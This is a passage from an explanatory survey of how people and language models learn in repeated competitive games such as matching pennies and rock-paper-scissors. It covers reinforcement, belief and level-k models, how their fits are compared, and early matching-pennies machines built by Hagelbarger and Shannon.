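The models are easier to tell apart in games with three moves, such as rock-paper-scissors. After losing with rock to paper, a reinforcement learner lowers the value of rock and has no new reason to prefer either alternative. A belief learner also leans towards scissors (a downgrade) over paper (an upgrade), because scissors would have won and paper would only have drawn. Players who faced random computers upgraded and downgraded about equally often after losses. This counts against belief learning with a short memory, but not against fictitious play, in which one more round hardly changes a belief based on a hundred.

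Nearly random play also makes the parameters hard to estimate. Ichimura and Bracht note that when the sensitivity parameter is zero, every choice is equally likely whatever the other parameters are, so the data contain no information about them. People playing matching pennies are often close to this point. Ichimura and Bracht also found that many combinations of sensitivity and δ with the same product fitted about equally well. An estimate of δ from such a game may therefore be unreliable even if it looks precise.

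The models also predict how two learners affect each other. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, analyzed a slightly simplified EWA for every kind of game with two players and two moves. In games like matching pennies, players who adapt quickly keep switching to the best reply to each other's play and never settle at the equilibrium. Each player's moves are then more persistent over time than they would be at equilibrium, which experimenters could check. But Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, found that reinforcement and belief models both predicted cycling around the equilibrium, so finding cycles would not show which kind of learning caused them.

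### How researchers compare the fits

Researchers usually measure fit by the *likelihood*, the probability a model gives to the choices people actually made. If the matcher in the example plays heads in round 4, that choice has a probability of 0.55 under the win-stay, lose-shift model and 0.27 under belief learning. One choice is weak evidence, so researchers multiply the probabilities over all rounds or, equivalently, add their logarithms. To compare games of different lengths, they can take the geometric mean. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 for three choices multiply to 0.168, and their geometric mean is the cube root of that product, 0.55, slightly better than the 0.50 from guessing.

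A model with more parameters can always be made to fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, because it can also adjust to chance patterns. One remedy is to subtract something for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and a lower score is better. Suppose someone stays after 60% of wins and shifts after 60% of losses in 100 rounds of matching pennies. The two-parameter model scores 143.8 and random play, which has no parameters, scores 138.6, so the BIC favors random play even if the habit is real. After 300 rounds with the same percentages, win-stay, lose-shift has the better score, but by less than one point.

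Another remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and test it on the rest. A model that has adjusted to chance patterns in the first set will do badly on the second. In the 1997 version of *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, reinforcement models often did better than belief models on the data used for fitting but worse on the data held back for testing.

The result also depends on what the model has to predict. Ichimura and Bracht distinguish between predicting each choice from the actual history and simulating a whole game from its starting conditions. Errors can build up in a simulated game, whereas a model predicting round by round is given the real history before each choice. After simulating data with known parameters, they recommend maximizing the likelihood of round-by-round choices, provided the experiment includes enough players. Adding rounds helps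 less than adding players when estimating players' initial attractions, because the influence of those attractions fades as the game goes on.

### Which models have fitted best

Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of three sets of experimental data and used it to predict the rest. It generally predicted better than both of its special cases, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games, the class that includes matching pennies. Their estimates of δ were typically about 0.5, which would mean that people weigh a payoff they missed half as heavily as one they received.

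EWA's flexibility requires several parameters. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong replaced most of them with formulas that change with a player's experience, leaving only one to estimate. Across seven games, this version did as well as the original at predicting behavior in games that neither had been fitted to, so the extra parameters had added little to those predictions.

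Nyarko and Schotter argue that such comparisons are unfair to belief learning, because researchers can see payoffs but must guess beliefs. They had people play a constant-sum game with two moves for 60 rounds. Before each choice, they asked players how likely the opponent was to make each move, and paid them for accurate answers. A model using these stated beliefs fitted better than EWA for 22 of the 28 people who kept the same opponent, and better than reinforcement learning for 20 of them. The other two models often predicted nearly the same probabilities from round to round, while players' choices changed constantly.

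Fictitious play had the same weakness, so the improvement came from asking people what they believed rather than from belief learning theory in general. The stated-belief model also used information that the other models lacked. Asking people about their opponent just before every move may lead them to think about the opponent more than they otherwise would.

Simple win-stay, lose-shift models have done well mainly in tasks where one person chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. In several such experiments they described choices better than standard reinforcement learning. Worthy and Maddox (2014), in *A Comparison Model of Reinforcement-Learning and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift Decision-Making Processes*, improved the fit of their own win-stay, lose-shift model using learning equations that the psychologist W. K. Estes published in 1950. They also combined the rule with reinforcement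 learning, and Criss, Malmberg and Townsend (2014) describe the result as a model in which choices depend on both a rule and the relative value of each option. Letting the probabilities of staying and shifting change with experience seems to help. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* also reports that the fixed two-parameter model performed worse than a learning version.

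These results don't carry over directly to competitive games, partly because "win" means something different there. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise* follows Worthy and Maddox in counting an outcome as a win if it is at least as good as the previous one, so earning 4 points is a win after earning 3 but a loss after earning 5. Under this definition, a draw in rock-paper-scissors would count as a win after a loss and as a loss after a win.

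Other models of rock-paper-scissors give the player a memory for sequences. In *A Dynamic ACT-R Model of Simple Games*, Lebiere and West (1999) used ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thinking. Their simulated player stores short sequences of the opponent's moves and retrieves the one that is most active in memory. If the opponent has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, the player predicts scissors, because scissors followed rock and paper the previous time, and so plays rock. Lebiere and West varied the length of the stored sequences and the amount of random noise, and compared the results with people's play. In work published in 2001, they concluded that people play as if they use the opponent's last two moves.

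A model like this explains a player's choices partly by the opponent's. When both players predict each other from recent moves, each one's choices affect the other's, and the result can look random even though neither is trying to play randomly. A win-stay, lose-shift model fitted to one player would not capture this interaction. However, a player who remembers two moves has nine possible combinations to learn from, and students did no better than chance against the patterned program that required them to learn nine.

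### Searching for a model automatically

Researchers devised all the models described so far. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, instead had a computer search for programs that predict people's choices. They used about 129,000 choices by 411 people from Brockbank and Vul's experiments with patterned and adaptive opponents. They also had four language models play the same 15 opponents, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. The language models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B. They received the rules and the full history before every move.

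The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs and keeps the most successful ones. Each program can have up to ten adjustable parameters. It takes in the last round and gives a probability for each next move. Wang and colleagues scored programs on how well they predicted choices and how simple their code was. They ran the search on half of the games. They then split the other half in two, fitted each program's parameters to one part and tested it on the other, then swapped the parts and did the same again.

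They compared the best program for each set of players with three alternatives:

| Alternative | How it predicts the next move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Gives every move a probability of 1/3 | Worse than all the other methods |
| Extended EWA | Keeps separate attractions for each combination of both players' last two moves | Worse than the discovered program for people and all four language models |
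| Recurrent neural network | Learns its own summary of the game so far | About equal for people and GPT OSS 120B, worse for the other three |

The neural network can capture almost any pattern, and the program for people matched it, which suggests that the program missed little that was predictable. Wang and colleagues attribute the network's weaker results on the other three models to overfitting. For every method, they reported the best of three attempts, chosen using the same games as the final comparison. This makes all the scores slightly too high but gives no method an obvious advantage.

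The victory over EWA is only limited evidence against it, because the comparison included the extended version but not the ordinary one. The extended version has 81 combinations of moves to learn about, and in a game of 300 rounds each comes up fewer than four times on average. It may have lost because it had too little experience of each combination.

### The programs for people and for language models

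Many programs predicted people's choices almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues examined the simplest one that scored within 0.005 of the best. That program has three main parts.

The largest part is a table of 27 values, which store how well each move has done depending on the player's own previous move and what the opponent has been playing. The program updates these values much as in reinforcement learning, with one learning rate for results that are better than expected and another for results that are worse. These two rates are the closest the program comes to having separate rates for win-stay and lose-shift. The second part is a running count of how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors, with recent moves counting most. The program uses this count as a forecast to help it select from the table. The last part is a tendency to repeat moves whatever their result,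 which people in many of the earlier experiments also showed.

The programs for the stronger language models differ mainly in how they keep track of the opponent:

| Players | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often each move occurs | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each other move | 9 |
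| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

An opponent who always upgrades plays all three moves equally often, so a long-run count of their moves doesn't help predict the next one. A record of which move follows which shows that paper always comes after rock. A record of which move follows each pair of moves also works against opponents whose next move depends on whether they have just stayed or shifted.

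The programs for all four language models also update the values of moves the player did not choose, using what those moves would have earned or, in some cases, a simpler adjustment, while the program for people does not. In EWA terms, this puts people closer to δ = 0, which seems to conflict with Camerer and Ho's estimates of about 0.5. But the count of the opponent's moves also carries information about what the unchosen moves would have earned, so people's use of missed payoffs may appear there instead.

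The size of the opponent record is similarly ambiguous. People won about 60% of rounds against opponents who always upgraded or always downgraded, which a simple count could not achieve alone. But if the count changes quickly, it mostly reflects the opponent's last move. The value table can then learn that scissors tends to win after the opponent has played rock, without recording that paper comes next. A program that learns values and one that predicts the opponent's moves would both exploit the same pattern.

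The programs nevertheless captured real differences in behavior. Even after Wang and colleagues refitted its parameters, the program found for people predicted the language models' choices less well than the programs found for those models. The models' programs likewise predicted people's choices less well than the program found for people. The programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models were nearly interchangeable.

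GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models also won more often than people overall. The difference was clearest against the two patterned opponents that responded to results, against which people won only about 40% of rounds. The three models found the patterns sooner, but people who kept playing eventually reached similar win rates. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex patterned opponent. Against the two hardest adaptive opponents, people won less than a third of rounds, while the stronger models won slightly more than a third. GPT OSS 120B got worse as games went on, perhaps because it struggled to use a long history.

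Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses supported by predictive accuracy and warn against reading them as descriptions of how people or language models decide. They also note that the program for people describes average behavior. Most people had played only one game, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everybody. A group of people with different fixed habits could produce the same average.

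The search may have favored familiar ideas, because the language model that wrote the programs was instructed to act as an expert in behavioral game theory and draw on the scientific literature. Nearly all the successful programs fitted to the choices of people and Gemini 2.5 Pro used value learning, and most also tracked the opponent. This similarity may partly reflect what the language model's training data contained about human learning.

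Wang and colleagues also found that the programs' win rates closely matched the players', especially against patterned opponents. But the programs received the real history before each choice, which is the easier of the two tests that Ichimura and Bracht describe. The match therefore doesn't show that a program would win as often if it played a whole game by itself.

### An agent that forms theories about its opponent

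None of these models forms an explicit theory such as "my opponent copies my last move", though people can describe their opponents this way. Hypothetical Minds, the language-model agent that Cross and colleagues compared with students, does form such theories. After each round, it proposes a description of the opponent's strategy in words. It keeps up to five of its best descriptions, uses each to predict the next move and updates their scores with the same formula as reinforcement learning:

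new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

The result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A description that starts at 0 and is always right scores 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 after its first four predictions. Once a description scores above 0.7, the agent relies on it and stops proposing new ones until the score falls again. The learning rate here applies to descriptions of the opponent instead of to moves.

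The agent, which used the language model GPT-4o, won 74% to 77% of rounds against the simple opponents it could beat. Without the part that proposes and tests theories, it won only 14% to 50% against the four simplest opponents, so GPT-4o's general ability doesn't explain why the agent resembled the students.

However, the resemblance is only approximate. Cross and colleagues measured the distance between the agent's seven win rates and the students' as 0.53, or typically about 20 percentage points per opponent. The same calculation gives about 6 points when two groups of the students are compared with each other. The largest mismatch was against the program that copied the player's last move. Students beat it easily, but the agent often misidentified it as a program that played the move that would beat the agent's last one, and won less than a third of rounds. When the agent used Llama 3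 instead of GPT-4o, it beat the copying program but did poorly against some patterns that it could exploit with GPT-4o.

Cross and colleagues then looked for the cause of the agent's failures. The agent did almost as well when it chose from a list of the seven true strategies as when it was told the right one, so it could recognize a correct theory. Keeping more than one theory in memory helped little, and making its proposals more varied lowered its win rates against the opponents it had been beating. A hint helped much more. When the instructions suggested checking whether the opponent's changes depended on the last result, the agent won 67% and 72% of rounds against the two programs that responded to results. An example of a similar strategy raised its win rates to only 47% and 58%.

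The same hint should help students too if they fail against result-based opponents because they never think of the right kind of rule, but it should help much less if they fail because they can't keep track of results and moves at the same time. The agent had both difficulties. It failed against the most complex opponent even with a full description of the strategy, which took 352 words and listed nine cases.

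## Models in which a win or a loss changes the depth of reasoning

In most learning models, a result changes how much a player values a move or what the player expects from the opponent. In the models below, it can also change how many steps ahead the player thinks. For example, a matching-pennies player who has just lost may suspect that the opponent predicted the last move, and so think one step further. Such changes are hard to detect because a change of habit can produce the same moves.

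### Level-k reasoning

*General Social Agents* (2025) uses the 11–20 game to illustrate the level-k scheme, in which each player responds to an imagined opponent one level below. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The natural level-0 choice is 20, the largest request. A level-1 player asks for 19 and expects 39 in total, a level-2 player asks for 18 and expects 38, and so on down to 11. Arad and Rubinstein, who devised the game, concluded from it and two variants that their players were a mixture of players at levels 0 to 3 and people choosing at random.

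Each of these levels has its own number, so we can infer a lot about a player's level from a single choice. Matching pennies has only two moves, so players at many different levels make the same move, and a single choice is less informative.

### Four levels, four simple rules

In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, a program hid treasure on the left or the right, and a person chose where to dig. The person was the matcher, winning if they dug on the side where the program had hidden the treasure. A level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat its last move, so a level-0 person digs where the program last hid the treasure, and a level-0 program hides it on the side where the person did not last dig.

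At higher levels, the person copies the move expected from a program one level below, while the program plays the opposite of the move expected from a person one level below. Going up two levels therefore reverses the person's choice, and going up four reverses it twice, so level 4 makes the same choices as level 0.

Suppose the person has just lost by digging on the left when the treasure was on the right:

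| Person's level | Where the person expects the treasure, and why | Next dig | Rule over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right, because the program will repeat its move | right (shift) | win-stay, lose-shift |
| 1 | Right, because the program expects another dig on the left | right (shift) | always change |
| 2 | Left, because the program expects a level-0 dig on the right | left (stay) | win-shift, lose-stay |
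| 3 | Left, because the program expects a level-1 dig on the right | left (stay) | always repeat |

A player can stay or shift after a win and stay or shift after a loss, so these four are the only fixed rules that depend only on the last result. Calling them levels of reasoning therefore doesn't add or exclude any such rule. The model's predictions depend on how people move from one rule to another.

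### How the model changes a player's level

Tian and colleagues assume that people may change level after every round, with different probabilities after wins and losses. A full model needs a probability for moving from each level to each other level, which means 12 probabilities after a win and 12 after a loss. That is too many to estimate well from one person's game.

Combining levels that make the same choice simplifies the model. After a win, levels 0 and 3 stay, while levels 1 and 2 shift. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 shift, while levels 2 and 3 stay. The model then needs only four probabilities, one for remaining in each pair.

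For example, suppose a person has just lost, and the program gives a probability of 0.7 that the person was at one of the levels that shift after losing. Let the probability of remaining in the shifting pair be 0.8, and the probability of remaining in the staying pair 0.4. A person in the staying pair then moves to the shifting pair with probability 0.6, so the probability of being in the shifting pair for the next choice is

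0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

People in the model also make mistakes. With the noise setting of 1.5 that Tian and colleagues used, a person makes the choice that fits their level with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The probability that the person shifts is therefore

0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.72

The program randomizes in the same way as the modeled person, playing to beat a shift 72% of the time and a stay 28% of the time. If the prediction is accurate, it wins 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of such rounds. A program that always played to beat a shift, the more likely choice, would win about 72%. Tian and colleagues accepted the lower win rate to make the program's method harder for people to work out.

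The person's next move then changes the estimate by Bayes's rule. A shift has a probability of 0.95 if the person is in the shifting pair and 0.05 otherwise, so a shift raises the probability that the person was in that pair from 0.74 to 0.98, and a stay lowers it to 0.12.

The shift doesn't separate the two levels within a pair. If levels 0 and 1 had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 before the shift, they keep that ratio and rise to about 0.70 and 0.28. The difference between the levels matters if the person then wins, because level 0 stays after a win and level 1 shifts. The program can therefore use a person's response to one result to predict their response to the other, unlike a model with separate habits for wins and losses.

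The program also estimates how readily each person changes level. It allows five possible values, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each of the four probabilities. Combined with the four levels, this gives 2,500 possible descriptions of the person, and the program updates the probability of each one after every round.

### The test against 30 people

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against a program that chose left or right at random. The order varied, and the volunteers did not know that the two programs used different methods. The non-random program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers, and its average lead kept growing through the game. The random program's average lead stayed close to zero.

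If each person had an even chance of beating the program, the program would beat at least 27 of 30 people only about four times in a million, so the volunteers' choices were clearly predictable. The program's advantage in each round may still have been modest, because a program that won 56% of the time would finish ahead of about 92% of its opponents over 150 rounds.

Tian and colleagues also ran the program against simulated people who followed the model exactly, with randomly drawn probabilities of changing level. The program's lead grew only slightly faster against them than against the volunteers, which Tian and colleagues take as indirect evidence that the model had captured important features of human play. But players with different habits can lose at the same rate. Someone who shifts after 72% of losses will lose about as often whether they are changing levels or following a fixed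 habit.

In the worked example, a simple habit gives the same predictions as changing levels of reasoning. Suppose the person loses again in the next round. The model then gives a probability of about 77% that they will shift if their last move was a shift, and 61% if it was a stay. A program could predict the same moves from a table of these two percentages, without modelling the person's reasoning. Tian and colleagues did not test their program against such a predictor, or against the pattern-matching method of Claude Shannon's 1953 "mind-reading machine".

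They also did not report the program's estimates of the probabilities of changing level, which could have shown whether the idea of a current level was useful. If the probabilities of remaining in the shifting and staying pairs were 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, a person would be in the shifting pair next with a probability of 0.8, whichever pair they were in before. They would shift after about 77% of losses regardless of their previous level, so a fixed habit would describe them just as well.

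Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond (2018), in *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, made a similar comparison for matching pennies. *Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or intend. Models with theory of mind fitted many players' choices, but a simpler rule based on the previous round described many others better.

### The Mod Game

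Levels of reasoning are easier to tell apart in a game with more moves. In Frey and Goldstone (2013), *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, 123 psychology students played the Mod Game in groups of two to ten. In each of 200 rounds, everyone chose one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle. A player earned a point for every other player whose number was exactly one lower, with 1 counting as one above 24. In some groups the rule was reversed, and a player earned a point for every other player whose number was exactly one higher.

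With three numbers, the game would resemble rock-paper-scissors, where players at levels 0 and 3 make the same move. With 24 numbers, the moves repeat only after 24 levels.

At equilibrium, players choose all 24 numbers equally often and independently of earlier rounds. The students instead tended to choose numbers close to one another's and to move around the circle together, scoring more points than random players would. They advanced by an average of 4.7 numbers per round, and the average advance grew by about 1.7 numbers over the 200 rounds.

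Frey and Goldstone interpret these figures as about 2.35 steps of reasoning, with a gain of 0.85 steps during the game. They assume that each step moves a player two numbers ahead, whereas each level in the ordinary level-k scheme moves a player only one. If everyone has just chosen 10, a level-1 player expects another 10 and chooses 11, while a level-2 player expects 11 and chooses 12. Counted this way, an advance of 4.7 would mean almost five levels, far more than the zero to three steps found in most games.

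The students may not have worked through the steps. They had six seconds for each choice and could see the whole circle, so they could have just kept moving ahead by roughly the same distance. About 53% of the time, the distance they moved was within two numbers of their previous one. Frey and Goldstone acknowledge this possibility, but argue that people who only tracked the group's speed could have settled on any speed, whereas most groups settled on modest forward movements.

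They suggest that players adjust their reasoning according to *learning direction theory*, in which people move towards what would have worked in the last round. Suppose a player advances from 5 to 10 and most of the others choose 12. The best choice would have been 13, so the player should advance further next time. If most of the others had chosen 7, the best choice would have been 8, and the player should advance less. The player might score nothing in either case, so the score alone doesn't show which way to adjust.

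As evidence for such adjustments, Frey and Goldstone note that players slowed down in 49% of the rounds in which they changed speed. Random variation around a steady speed would also produce slowing about half the time. Their analysis of speed included the round number, the group's size and the version of the game, but not whether the player had just scored. The main results exclude every group with a player who had repeated one number for at least 25 rounds, but adding these groups back left the results much the same.

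People can also reason further in the Mod Game when their opponents do. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had people play against programs that used different orders of theory of mind. A first-order player considers what the opponent thinks, a second-order player considers what the opponent thinks the player is thinking, and so on. People adjusted to the program's order. Those who knew they faced second- and third-order programs used up to fourth-order reasoning and scored more points as a result.

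### Learning the opponent's level

*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) studied how 553 people make this adjustment in games like rock-paper-scissors. Some played against each other and some against programs fixed at level 0, 1 or 2. In the paper's model, called CHASE, a level-0 player tends to repeat the moves they have played most often recently. Higher-level players respond to that tendency, and a player estimates the opponent's level from the opponent's moves.

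The following table shows what each program would do if only the last round counted:

| Program's level | Program's next move | Person's best reply after a win | After a loss | After a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | repeats its own last move | stay | downgrade | upgrade |
| 1 | plays what beats the person's last move | downgrade | downgrade | downgrade |
| 2 | downgrades from its own last move | downgrade | upgrade | stay |

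A person will make these replies whether they identify the program's level or learn by trial and error which response works after each result. The real programs used more than one past round and sometimes departed from their rule, so neither approach would succeed every time.

Each program kept the same level for 40 rounds, and participants did not know when it would change. About 80% of people adapted to all three levels, although they scored lower against the higher ones. CHASE also predicted choices better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play and EWA (the model that combines reinforcement and belief learning). Buergi and colleagues do not describe a model with fixed probabilities of staying, upgrading and downgrading after each result.

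In CHASE, a player updates their estimate of the opponent's level from the opponent's move, and a win or loss does not itself change that estimate. Suppose a player thinks levels 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that a level-0 opponent would play rock with probability 0.7 and a level-1 opponent with probability 0.2. If the opponent plays rock, the probability of level 0 rises to 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. It rises by the same amount whether the player won with paper or lost with scissors.

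People can still change level more often after losses than after wins. They usually play to beat the move they expect, so they are more likely to lose or draw when the opponent does something unexpected. The unexpected move also changes their estimate of the opponent's level. A researcher who found that people often change level after losing would therefore need to check whether they were responding to the loss or to the opponent's move.

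Buergi and colleagues have some evidence on this point from brain scans. They used the brain activity of 48 people to predict how much each round should have changed the person's estimate, according to CHASE. The predicted and calculated changes had an average correlation of 0.82, and of 0.67 in a new group of 47 people. They checked that neither surprise at the opponent's move nor the points won could explain the result, so winning and losing alone are unlikely to have produced the signal. But the scans can't show independently that people were thinking about levels, because CHASE calculated the changes being predicted.

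The ToMk model predicted people's choices less well than CHASE, but it comes closer to applying win-stay, lose-shift to levels of reasoning. Its players have a confidence score for each way of predicting the opponent, and the score rises after a correct prediction and falls after a wrong one. If a score of 0.6 moves 30% of the way towards 1 or 0, it becomes 0.72 after a correct prediction and 0.42 after a wrong one. A player who acts on a correct prediction wins the round, so winning usually raises confidence in the current way of reasoning. The match with win-stay, lose-shift is not exact, because players combine replies from several levels and a correct prediction doesn't always raise the score if a simpler one would also have been right.

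Simulations can test whether deeper reasoning helps players win. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated players with different orders of theory of mind competing in four games. In rock-paper-scissors, players with higher orders outperformed those with lower ones. This shows that reasoning about an opponent can be useful, but not how often people do it.

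### Does a talent for such reasoning help?

If players win by reasoning about each other's thoughts, people who are better at it should score higher. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) had 433 online workers take several tests of theory of mind and play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In one test, the workers answered questions about stories in which characters had beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to five levels deep.

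Of these people, 87 played a program that always stayed after winning and upgraded after losing. Another 96 played a version that upgraded after 80% of its losses and downgraded after the rest. The other 250 played each other in pairs. People who did better on the story test scored somewhat higher against the first program, but not reliably higher against the second program or against other people.

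However, a person could beat the first program just by noticing its pattern, because it did not reason about the person. A second analysis, which combined the tests into two broad abilities, gave almost the opposite result. Neither ability was associated with scores against the first program, but against the second program and against people, one was associated with higher scores and the other with lower scores.

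The game was probably too short for a clear answer. Luck alone would make a random player's score over 20 rounds vary by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues also made dozens of comparisons between test scores and results in the game, so one or two could appear reliable by chance. They did not analyze how players' reasoning changed after winning or losing.

Reasoning well about a single round may also be a different skill from learning during a game. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, had people play a repeated competitive game with two moves. Most players best fitted a model in which they anticipate how their moves will influence the opponent's next ones, and fewer than 10% best fitted ordinary reinforcement learning. But the sophistication of people's play was not directly related to their depth of reasoning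 in games played only once.

### Levels over a whole prisoner's dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player at level 1 or above defects, so the choice doesn't show how deeply they reason. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, therefore define levels over strategies for the whole repeated game. They had 394 students play 25 games, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. At the start of each game, students chose one of ten strategies for a computer to carry out. The list included permanent defection, grim and several versions of tit-for-tat, but not win-stay, lose-shift.

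In this model, a level-0 player chooses among the ten strategies at random. A level-1 player thinks that everyone else does this and chooses a strategy that performs well against that mix. A level-2 player expects others to choose as a level-1 player would, and responds to those choices.

In the first and last games, students also estimated how many others would choose each strategy. These estimates matter because students at different levels of reasoning can choose the same strategy. One student might choose permanent defection expecting the others to choose at random, and another might choose it expecting them to defect.

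Gill and Rosokha allowed for some error in both the choices and the estimates. They set the allowance at the value that let them assign the most students to exactly one level.

| Choices and estimates fit | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Students were more likely to fit level 2 in the last game, and those with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to fit level 2 than level 1. Experience could have caused the change without making anyone reason more deeply. Students saw how each opponent played, so they could learn which strategies were more common. If these were the ones a level-1 player would choose, a student who simply remembered past games could end up with the same estimates as a level-2 player.

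Gill and Rosokha compare the whole group's results at the beginning and end, and say they do not study how individuals responded to experience. Their data therefore can't show whether a student was more likely to change level after a bad game than after a good one.

### Measuring the effect of a win or a loss

None of these studies reports how often people change their level of reasoning after wins and after losses. The program in the treasure game estimated these probabilities for each person as it played, but Tian and colleagues published only its scores. Runco (2025), in *Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback*, estimates each player's level in all ten rounds of a game. Those players did not learn their results between rounds, so any changes in level cannot have been responses to wins or losses.

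The Mod Game would suit such a test because the distance a player advances roughly measures their level in every round. A researcher could take players who fell equally far short of most of the group and compare those who scored a point, by landing one ahead of a straggler, with those who scored nothing. Both groups would have the same reason to advance further next time. If those who scored nothing changed their distance more, that would suggest that failing to score has an effect of its own.

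## Programs built to predict and beat people

A program can exploit a person's habit whether it comes from reflex, learning or reasoning. It only needs a record of what the person did in similar rounds and a rule for deciding when to rely on that record. Engineers built the first machines of this kind in the 1950s.

### Hagelbarger's machine

David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a machine to play matching pennies against his colleagues. He made it from relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he presented it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which might help a telephone company serve customers whose needs keep changing.

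The machine was the matcher, so it won when its move agreed with the person's. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, explain its rules. Before each play the machine was in one of eight states, which depended on three facts:

- whether it had won or lost the play before last
- whether it had then played the same move again or a different one
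- whether it had won or lost the last play

Each state had its own counter, which started at zero. After a play in that state, the counter rose by one if repeating the machine's previous move would have won, and fell by one if changing it would have won. The counter could not go above +3 or below −3, which limited the influence of old plays. After ten visits in a row where repeating would have won, it stood at +3, and four visits where changing would have won then brought it down to −1.

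The machine also stored the results of its last two plays in each state, which determined how closely it followed the counter:

| Last two plays in this state | Next move |
|---|---|
| Won both | follows the counter |
| Won one | follows the counter with odds of three to one |
| Lost both | chooses at random with equal odds |

The random choice limited the damage if a person had worked out what the machine would do next.

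Tian and colleagues report that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. With an even chance on every play, it would have won about 4,898 on average, with a standard deviation of √9,795/2, or 49.5. It won 320 more than that average, a difference of 6.5 standard deviations. Luck alone would produce a record this good about once in 20 billion attempts. But the advantage was small, at about 6.5 more wins than losses per hundred plays.

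### Shannon's simpler machine

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a colleague of Hagelbarger's, built a rival machine with about half as many relays. Boing Boing quotes his 1953 memo, which lists eight situations from the person's side. In one, the person wins, plays the same move again and loses. For each situation, the machine stored whether the person had then stayed or changed the last two times. If the person had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted it again. Otherwise it played at random. Storing two responses for each of eight situations takes 16 bits of memory, which matches the figure in a South China Morning Post book review.

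In a game with two moves, switching to the person's point of view only changes the labels, although Breazu and colleagues describe it as the main difference between the machines. If the machine lost, repeated its move and won, then the person must have won, changed and lost. Both machines therefore sorted the past into the same eight groups, but they differed in what they stored for each group and when they played at random.

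The following plays against Shannon's machine are invented. The person follows win-stay, lose-shift until the last one.

| Play | Person's situation | Stored responses | Machine | Person | Person's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | heads (random) | heads | loss |
| 2 | – | – | tails (random) | tails | loss |
| 3 | lost, changed, lost | none | heads (random) | heads | loss |
| 4 | lost, changed, lost | changed | heads (random) | tails | win |
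| 5 | lost, changed, won | none | tails (random) | tails | loss |
| 6 | won, stayed, lost | none | heads (random) | heads | loss |
| 7 | lost, changed, lost | changed, changed | tails (prediction) | tails | loss |
| 8 | lost, changed, lost | changed, changed | heads (prediction) | tails | win |

The person wins play 8 by staying with the same choice. This disrupts the stored pattern, so the machine will play at random the next time this situation arises. If the person had changed again, they would have lost and returned to the same situation. Someone who always followed win-stay, lose-shift would lose every remaining play.

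A weaker habit costs much less. Consider again a person who stays after 55% of wins and shifts after 65% of losses. When this person has just lost, the machine's two stored responses are both shifts 42% of the time, both stays 12% of the time, and mixed 46% of the time. The machine's chance of winning is then

0.42 × 0.65 + 0.12 × 0.35 + 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.545

The same calculation gives 0.505 after the person's wins, and the machine wins about 53% of plays overall. An opponent who knew the two percentages would win 61%. So a machine with such a short memory can win only slightly more than half the time against someone whose habits are quite exploitable.

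### The two machines against each other

Hagelbarger reported that the two machines played each other several thousand times, with a third machine as umpire, and that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues programmed both machines and had them play ten games of 200 plays:

| Plays so far | Hagelbarger's average wins | Shannon's average wins | Games in which Shannon's led |
|---|---|---|---|
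| 50 | 23.1 | 26.9 | 7 of 10 |
| 100 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 10 of 10 |
| 200 | 87.2 | 112.8 | 10 of 10 |

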